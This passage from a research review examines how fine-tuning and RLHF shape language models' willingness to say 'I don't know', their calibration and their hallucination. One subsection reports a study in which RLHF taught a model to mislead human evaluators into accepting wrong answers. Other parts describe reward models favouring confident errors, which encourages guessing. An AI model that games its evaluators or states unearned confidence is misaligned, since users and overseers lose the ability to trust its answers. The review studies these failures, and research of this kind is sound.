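That is about 76 correct answers and 14 errors per 1,000 questions, instead of 470 and 530. Almost all the errors disappear, but so do five out of six correct answers. The same scoring rule can be rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −3. The model then scores about 76 − 42 = 34 points, while perfect selection would score about 470.

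The rise from 47% to 84% shows that the models did not decline at random, but an outside filter would have done about as well. Moon used P(True) to pick as many questions as each checkpoint had answered, and scored both selections on the same answers. The filter's selection was 87% correct and the model's own was 85%, a difference well within the margin of error. The line seems to have moved the models far along the accuracy-rejection curve, where few answers remain, without raising the curve.

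That point suits some thresholds much better than others. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, the models answered just 7% of the questions. A filter that released answers when a recalibrated P(True) exceeded 0.5 answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. Its gain over declining every question was nearly four times the models' gain.

This comparison favours the filter, because Moon calibrated it with correct answers from the same question sets. A filter calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at t = 0.75 answered too many questions and scored worse than the "I abstain" line.

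The models may have followed the rule even though their caution stayed constant. A model that gives almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right would correctly decline almost every question at all three thresholds. OLMo 3, for example, consistently declined 483 of the 500 questions when the prompt included the line. It got 32% of those right when told to answer, so even if it followed the rule, it declined many questions that it could have answered correctly.

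### Abstention at each training stage

Moon's results by training stage are the closest match to the question about RLHF, because they cover answerable questions before and after preference optimisation. The table gives results for 1,000 questions with the scoring rule at t = 0.75 and no "I abstain" line. On the scale where an error costs 3 points, the average score is

$$\text{coverage} \times (4 \times \text{accuracy} - 3)$$

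so the accuracy of the released answers follows from the published scores and abstention rates, to within about a percentage point.

| Recipe | Abstention: SFT → preference optimisation → final | Accuracy when answering: SFT → preference optimisation → final |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% → 70% → 70% | 37% → 52% → 56% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% → 6% → 5% | 60% → 64% → 62% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% → 3% → 5% | 51% → 54% → 54% |
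| SmolLM3 3B | 7% → 12% → 10% | 46% → 48% → 51% |

The score improved between SFT and preference optimisation in all four recipes, but it stayed below zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, abstention barely changed, so nearly all the improvement must have come from more correct answers. SmolLM3 abstained slightly more often but still answered 88% of the questions.

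With OLMo 3, by contrast, most of the answers that preference optimisation removed were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, errors fell from about 330 to 145, while correct answers fell from about 190 to 155.

Another of Moon's measures supports this reading. It compares the model's abstentions with those of a filter that has the same coverage and relies on the model's judgement, before answering, of whether it knows the answer. After SFT, OLMo 3 withheld 12.5 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the filter did, but this gap fell to 4.2 after DPO. Moon warns that such comparisons are fragile, but the gap narrowed between SFT and DPO under each alternative scoring method.

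Preference optimisation seems to have improved verbal abstention on facts in one of the four recipes, OLMo 3. This is the only one of the four with its own preference data, so the difference may come from the replies that the data favours, or it may come from other parts of the recipe.

The effect of preference optimisation also depends on the prompt. With the "I abstain" line at t = 0.75, Tülu 3 abstained on about 92% of the questions after SFT, 70% after DPO and 76% at the end of training. Preference optimisation thus made it abstain less often when the prompt explicitly offered that option, even though the same stage raised its recall in *AbstentionBench*.

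The number of abstentions depends on what counts as one. Without the line, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 almost never said in the first sentence that they did not know. The grader, another language model, counted their replies as abstentions because it found no attempt at an answer. A rule that searches the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" would count almost none of them.

### How training examples shape replies to unfamiliar questions

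Different training recipes should give different results if models learn from particular training examples what to write when they don't know something. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a training question unfamiliar if the base model does badly on it after seeing a few worked examples. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

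Training on a familiar question can build on what the base model already knows. On an unfamiliar one, the model has little to connect the question with the right answer, but it can still reduce its average loss by learning one general reply for all such questions. Kang and colleagues write this blind guess as

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

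where L is the training loss and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example i. P(y) does not depend on the question, so it is the single distribution of replies that does best on the unfamiliar examples as a group. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

A multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B shows the effect. The correct options in the familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but in the unfamiliar ones they were B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model's predictions favoured the right answer when the subject was familiar and moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

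On TriviaQA, the researchers trained three versions of the model:

- With correct answers to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions only, it increasingly wrote "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, it declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

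The third version is the important control. It learned to write "I don't know" from as many examples as the second, but did not learn when to write it. A developer who adds refusals to the training data without checking what the model knows would therefore make the model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain.

This also suggests how ordinary SFT could encourage a model to make up answers. The people who write example answers may know facts that the model does not. Although these examples are correct, they train the model to produce something that looks like an answer when it doesn't know one.

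Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 2 points and an error scored −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a guess could not score lower. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. With a chance p of being right, the average reward for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, so answering beats a score of 0 on average only if p is above 0.6. These rewards came from checking the answers, so the experiment does not show how training on human preferences would affect abstention.

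Reward models can also guess when scoring unfamiliar replies. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data are correct replies, it learns to give unfamiliar replies high scores, whether or not they are true. Reinforcement learning would then reward made-up facts. In tests on biographies and on film and book plots, a reward model trained on replies from GPT-3.5 overrated replies about unfamiliar subjects.

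Kang and colleagues built another reward model from Llama 2 7B and trained it on replies that Llama 2 7B had written. When Llama 2 7B wrote about something unfamiliar, the reply was usually wrong and got a low score, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced far fewer false statements than with the first one, and about as many true ones.

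The account is clearest for things that a model does not know at all. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar. A confidence filter is most useful for these questions, which a model might answer correctly six times out of ten. The researchers also acknowledge that they trained their models for specific tasks, not as general assistants.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

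A model can write "I don't know" at the right time only if its internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at once.

The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some autoencoder features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four subjects. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the signal existed before the model was trained as an assistant.

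The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. It even made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and preventing the model from representing the "unknown" feature reduced them a great deal.

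In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which they normally use to look up facts. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes made to the model's activity were also large, about twice the size of its normal activity at that point. The experiments therefore show that these features can cause a refusal, but not how much they contribute to ordinary refusals.

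*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked it, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

In the assistant format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features for known people and known answers suppress them. A question about Michael Jordan activates these "known" features, so the model answers "Basketball", but a question about Michael Batkin does not, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

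When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes wrote words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The researchers needed strong interventions to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

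Both studies suggest that models can already distinguish familiar from unfamiliar subjects before they are trained as assistants, and that this training links the distinction to saying they do not know. Neither study shows whether SFT or RLHF creates the link. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, mentions training data chosen to encourage refusals, so the developers taught at least some of this behaviour on purpose.

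A familiar name in a question can lead a model to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Such errors are especially hard to avoid through verbal abstention, because the name helps to switch off the refusal.

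Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that could help filter out wrong answers. Among questions that the chat model Gemma 2B answered, one internal feature separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature also responds to text about things that are unknown or undisclosed. The model answered these questions even though its internal activity carried some information about which answers were wrong.

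Later work suggests that such information can influence whether a model abstains. According to Moon's summary, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, helps cause it. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the stated threshold was only 10%, so a model can base its abstentions on confidence and still abstain far more often than its instructions require.

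## What theory predicts RLHF does to confidence and abstention

The objective that RLHF maximises has an exact solution. One can use it to calculate how a given pattern of human preferences should change a model's abstention rate, its confidence and the order in which a filter withholds its answers. Real training only approximates this solution, and some of the best-known predictions about guessing depend on how training departs from it.

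### The exact optimum

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives to reply y, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the starting model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The RLHF objective introduced earlier, averaged over replies, is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The best solution, which is also the starting point of DPO, is

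$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proves this by substitution. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

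Z does not depend on π, and the remaining sum is the divergence from π\*, so J is largest when π equals π\*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLHF and RLVR differ only in where the reward comes from, so the result covers both.

The formula is easiest to use on two replies at a time, because Z cancels:

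$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward replies the starting model could write. With no penalty, the optimal model always gives a single top-scoring reply, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. Such a model's answers don't vary, so their spread can't be used to measure its doubt. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives this as one reason to preserve the full distribution during training.

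### When raters prefer an answer to "I don't know"

Suppose every answer earns 2 points more than "I don't know", and β is 1. Under the reward model's formula, a 2-point gap means a person would choose the answer over "I don't know" about 88% of the time. Training then divides the odds of abstaining by e², or about 7.4. A model that abstained half the time before training would abstain about 12% of the time afterward, because its odds of abstaining would fall from 1 to 0.135.

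| Abstention before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 55% | 14% |
| 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The last column applies when developers train again with the same reward and measure the penalty from the newly trained model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k, so a modest preference can grow with each round. The equivalence holds only for the optimum. In the paper's experiments, repeated rounds reached a higher true reward than one round with a lower β.

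Every question's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of questions by how likely the model is to answer them does not change. A filter that scored questions by the probability of "I don't know" would withhold the same questions in the same order as before.

People who see only the replies would notice that, after training, the model answers more questions but gets a smaller share of them right. Suppose that half of the questions are familiar, with 10% abstention and 90% accuracy, and half are unfamiliar, with 90% abstention and 10% accuracy. Before training, the model answers 50% of the questions and gets 82% of those right. After one round of training, it answers 72% and gets 65% of those right. Yet a filter that withheld answers to the half of the questions on which the model was more likely to abstain would release answers with 90% accuracy both before and after training.

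The equal gap is a strong assumption. Raters might reward a confident guess more on an obscure subject because they cannot check it. If the gap is 1 on a familiar question and 4 on an obscure one, abstention falls from 20% to 8% on the familiar question and from 50% to 2% on the obscure one. The model then abstains less often on the obscure question, even though it is less likely to answer that one correctly.

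### When the reward favours likely answers

Training can also change confidence among the answers themselves. Suppose the reward rises with the starting model's own log-probability, so that r(y) = c log $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$(y). The optimum then raises each probability to a power and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

With two options and a power of 3, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064) = 0.77, and one of 0.8 becomes 0.98. If the original values were calibrated, the model is now overconfident, but the two questions keep the same order when ranked by confidence. Temperature scaling with T = 3 restores the original probabilities exactly. The rise in Moon's fitted temperatures during preference optimisation is consistent with this kind of sharpening.

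With more than two options, the order of questions by confidence can change, as it can under temperature scaling. Suppose one question has two options at 0.5 each, and another has a leading option at 0.45 and eleven others at 0.05 each. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing leaves the first question's options at 0.5 but raises the second question's leading option to 0.2025/(0.2025 + 0.0275) = 0.88, because squaring shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. A confidence filter that would have withheld the second question before the first now does the reverse.

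Semantic entropy has the same problem. If each option is a separate meaning, sharpening leaves entropy at 0.69 on the first question but lowers it from 2.01 to 0.65 on the second, so the second question goes from having the higher entropy to having the lower. Free-form questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice ones, so there are more ways for sharpening to reorder them.

Training can also make a wrong answer more likely than the right one when the right answer's probability is split among several wordings. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over six wordings, and a wrong answer has 40% in a single wording. If training squares the probability of each wording and rescales the results to sum to 100%, the wrong answer ends up with 73%. Grouping the wordings by meaning after training cannot repair this, because those of the right answer then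 total only 27%.

The RLHF reward contains no term for the model's own probabilities, so any sharpening of this kind has to come from a correlation between reward and probability. Raters may prefer common answers, to which the model also gives high probability, or they may prefer true ones. Suppose the model gives its leading answer 70% and a single rival 30% on each of two questions, and the leading answer is right only on the first. If true answers earn 1 point more at β = 1, the right answer rises to 86% on the first question, and the true answer takes the lead with 54% on the second. The model is now right on both questions, and less confident on the one it used to get wrong. Whether RLHF improves the ranking therefore depends on whether its reward favors true answers or common ones.

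### Why grading can reward guessing

A widely discussed explanation of false answers concerns how tests score abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but its output would then no longer match the text it was trained to predict.

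Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests discourage this because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both an error and "I don't know". As with Tülu 3's reward, guessing scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Someone who guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays gets about 10 right and outscores someone who declines them all. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit but may score "I don't know" below a reply that contains made-up facts.

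In a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that developers use test scores to choose their data, algorithms and models, and therefore tend to reject changes that make a model more cautious.

Their experiment on SimpleQA illustrates this. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question twice and abstained if they judged the two replies inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points per error, the same technique improved every model's score. Scores also improved with no penalty, but in that case the models chose the better of their two replies, so the result does not test abstention.

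This explains which models developers select more than it explains what RLHF rewards during training. OpenAI states in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, extends the argument to reinforcement learning itself. In comments reported by IBM Think, he says that training that rewards only right answers reinforces a model's failure to say "I don't know". His description fits RLVR, as in Tülu 3, better than RLHF.

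Even under a right-or-wrong reward, the exact optimum does not produce more wrong guesses than the initial model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the solution for this case, which multiplies the probability of each correct reply by exp(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model initially answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 40% of the time and says "I don't know" 30% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum is 54% right, 26% wrong and 20% abstention. Errors and abstentions shrink in the same proportion because both earn zero reward.

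That optimum requires the model to learn the right answer to each training question. A model that cannot do so may still learn how often to answer. If training leaves the mix of its answers unchanged and adjusts only its willingness to give one, the best log-odds of answering rise by

$$\frac{\text{average reward for answering} - \text{reward for abstaining}}{\beta}$$

With a right-or-wrong reward, the numerator is p, the chance that an answer is right. At p = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the log-odds of answering rather than abstaining rise by 2. If the model starts out abstaining on 50% of questions, abstention falls to 12% and wrong answers rise from 45% to 79% of all replies. This reward therefore increases guessing when a model cannot tell which of its answers is right.

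Even when the reward removes most of the model's written abstentions, its willingness to answer may still be usable as a confidence score. At p = 0.3, the log-odds of answering rise by 6, and abstention falls from 50% to 0.25%. But if the model can adjust to p on each question, it becomes most willing to answer the questions it is most likely to get right.

RLHF can behave differently because raters may prefer "I don't know" to a false answer. Let $r_C$, $r_0$ and $r_W$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. If $r_C$ is above $r_W$, answering has the higher average reward when

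$$p > \frac{r_0-r_W}{r_C-r_W}$$

Suppose people prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 60% of the time. The reward gaps are then about 2 and 0.4, so guessing earns more reward on average than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 17%. Raising that threshold to 75% would require a gap of 6 between "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which means people would have to prefer "I don't know" 99.8% of the time. If raters usually prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because they cannot spot the error, guessing always earns more reward than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) predicts that reward models will learn raters' preference for confident answers, which would lower the threshold.

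*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the grading argument on the grounds that a model cannot "guess", since it only computes the next token and has no way to withhold output. This is a fair objection to comparing a model with a student sitting an exam, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because "I don't know" is a reply with a probability like any other. Kang and colleagues changed how often a model wrote it by changing the reward.

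A more serious objection is that the argument relies on two causes, missing knowledge and bad incentives, without an experiment to separate them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model lacks the knowledge in both cases, but the honest reply differs between them.

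### Schulman's case for reinforcement learning

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that a model can learn when to abstain from reinforcement learning but not from imitation. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a model is trained to imitate the answer "Solo" to a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. This teaches the model to report what it knows if it already knows the answer, but to name a film without knowing the answer if it doesn't.

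The person writing the example cannot tell these cases apart, and examples of "I don't know" may likewise teach a model to decline questions it could answer. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues more generally that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates someone who knows more than it does, and underconfident when it imitates someone who knows less.

Schulman's proposed solution relies on the model having some internal estimate of whether it knows an answer, at least for simple questions. Imitation can first teach the model phrases that express doubt. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own replies, so the model can learn to connect those phrases with its internal estimate.

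The formula for willingness to answer shows how this could work. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error earns −1, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1. With β = 0.25, a model that starts by answering half the time would end up answering 96% of the time when p is 0.9 and 4% of the time when p is 0.1. The rater needs to know only whether each answer is correct, not the value of p. But without a usable signal of p, the model can learn only one abstention rate for all questions.

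Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and adds a practical difficulty. If a model never writes "I don't know", RLHF has no abstentions to reinforce, so some supervised training may be needed first. A model that rarely abstains has a milder version of this problem, even at the exact optimum. If it starts out abstaining 1% of the time and abstaining earns 2 more points of reward than answering, at β = 1, the rate rises only to 7%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes more generally how the trained model inherits imbalances from the model it started with.

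Schulman himself doubted that the RLHF reward was good enough for this purpose. Raters may lack the information to check a claim, so they reward what sounds right. He also noted that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which reply is better but does not effectively measure how much better. The gap between two replies' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one, not how harmful an error is. If raters prefer "I don't know" to a dangerous error in only 60% of comparisons, the gap is 0.4, the same as for a trivial error with the same split. Goldberg suggests a high score for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but ordinary rankings do not guarantee those gaps.

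Imitation need not teach a model to make things up, because developers can find out what the model knows before they write its training examples. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that learning new facts in fine-tuning went along with more errors about facts the model already knew, which supports Schulman's diagnosis. But it also discusses removing the unknown examples or changing their answers to "I don't know". *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies this idea claim by claim, adjusting each training reply according to which of its claims the base model knows. The control experiment by Kang and colleagues, which placed "I don't know" targets at random, shows why developers need to check what the model knows.

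A commenter on Goldberg's essay raises a different objection, that the InstructGPT results show fewer hallucinations after SFT than after RLHF. Another reader replies that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. These results don't settle the question for factual recall, because Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks where the reply should contain only information from the prompt. A model could do well on those tasks without being able to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

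### What depends on imperfect training

The exact optimum supports the predictions about reward gaps. If the reward favors answering equally on every question, the model abstains less but the order of questions stays the same. A reward that increases with the model's own probabilities makes it overconfident and can reorder questions with several options. In principle, anyone who has the reward model can recover the starting model's confidence by multiplying each final probability by exp(−r/β) and rescaling.

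It does not describe how training on one question affects another, because each prompt has its own solution. Schulman's argument and the prediction that a right-or-wrong reward leads to more false guesses both depend on this kind of generalisation. They assume that the model cannot learn every correct answer and has to learn a habit instead.

Training also misses the optimum in ways that could damage confidence scores. PPO and similar algorithms maximise approximations of the objective. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a series of stand-ins for what developers really want, and each one can take the trained model further from that goal.

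DPO can overstate a preference because its loss on a pair of replies keeps falling as the gap between them grows. If the data contain a pair only once, with the answer preferred to "I don't know", the best fit to that pair is an infinite gap, even if 12% of people would have chosen the abstention. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes that β then does not effectively limit divergence from the starting model. In practice, developers stop training long before the gap becomes infinite, so the result depends partly on when they stop.

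A small β creates a different problem when the model cannot represent the exact solution. Under a right-or-wrong reward, that solution keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among all correct replies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that training will instead drift towards a few replies, because it is much easier for a model to put nearly all its probability on one correct reply by making each successive token almost certain. This could mislead a confidence filter if the same concentration carries over to questions the model gets wrong, because its sampled answers to those questions would then agree as well.

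Agreement among samples is not proof of imperfect training, however. If two answers start at 60% and 40% and the first has a reward advantage of only 0.5, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 gives it 99.6%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to separate the two causes, using the chance C that two sampled replies are identical:

$$C(\hat\pi)-C(p) = \big[C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)\big] + \big[C(\pi^*)-C(p)\big]$$

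Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model (the paper averages over training runs) and p is the distribution of human replies it should ideally match. The first bracket is the part due to imperfect training, and the second is the part due to the objective. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 between two replies (C = 0.52), the exact optimum splits 77 to 23 (C = 0.65), and the trained model splits 90 to 10 (C = 0.82). Of the total increase of 0.30, the objective accounts for 0.13 and imperfect training for 0.17. The paper does not measure these two parts in real preference-trained models. A researcher with access to the starting model and the reward model could estimate them by sampling replies from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r/β), although a few samples would dominate the estimate if β is small.

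## What human raters and reward models prefer

RLHF can teach a model to abstain at the right time only if raters, and the reward model trained on their choices, score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Few researchers have tested that comparison directly. Most have instead studied hedged answers, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", or confident wrong ones. They find that hedging usually makes a reply less popular and that people miss many confident errors.

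### Hedging in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for phrases that express doubt or certainty. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen replies and 5.02% of rejected ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen replies and 2.95% of rejected ones. Raters preferred plain statements, which they chose 9% more often than either hedged or emphatic ones.

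The penalty for hedging is small. Every pair has one chosen and one rejected reply, so by these percentages raters chose about 47% of the hedged replies. Under the reward model's formula, that is a reward gap of only 0.12 points. Some of the penalty may also be justified, because the count does not record which hedged replies were wrong.

Readers treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on replies with plain openings 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones about 10%.

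In another test, 25 new participants answered 50 questions with feedback after each one. The AI hedged only when it was wrong, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time (the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth). Hedges can therefore be very useful to someone who has to act on an answer, even if raters like hedged replies slightly less.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

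Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's rating the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 replies, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group rated the same replies from 1 to 5.

One likely reason is that refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. But most of the requests were ones a model could fulfil, so the result does not show how raters would treat "I don't know" in response to a question the model would get wrong.

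The researchers then had models write 1,500 more replies, some with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 replies themselves. This table gives the share of replies marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
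| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative replies, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked 60 or fewer replies per style, so the differences between styles are uncertain. But the error rate crowdworkers reported for authoritative replies was less than a tenth of the researchers', a gap too large to dismiss as chance.

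### Wrong answers after RLHF

If raters miss confident errors, RLHF may teach a model to make errors that are harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 evaluators and a version of Llama 2 7B. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second test, 10 other evaluators, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge each program written by another model. Each test used 250 questions.

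The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. Evaluators had a reason to be careful, since they earned $3 for a correct judgement on this task and $1.50 for a wrong one.

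The reading model always had to choose an answer, so the experiment did not test abstention, but the results suggest how further rounds of feedback could discourage it. Suppose each accepted answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.5. At the first reward's acceptance rates, a wrong answer would earn an average of 0.41 points before RLHF and 0.65 after it. After RLHF, the model would therefore score higher by guessing than by abstaining, even when it had no chance of being right.

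### How reward models score confidence

A reward model can turn a slight human preference into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model trained on the four datasets they had searched. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. The 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording implies that people would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did in the datasets. The test may have exaggerated the gap because its replies were short stock phrases, unlike most of the training data.

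Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested that same model and four more recent ones on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and maths. They hedged some answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

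All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on these scores would favour confident errors over hedged answers, although the result does not show how the reward models would score "I don't know".

Reward models also tend to favor replies that state high numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a reply differed only in this score, both a conventional reward model and a DPO model used as one generally gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether the reply was originally the preferred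 or the rejected one.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on these artificial confidence scores. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, each with a high score h and a low score l, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

This raises the reward for high confidence in good replies and for low confidence in bad ones. The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$:

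$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a reply scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a reply one point below average, the signs are reversed.

These are the results on SciQ, where AUROC is based on stated confidence:

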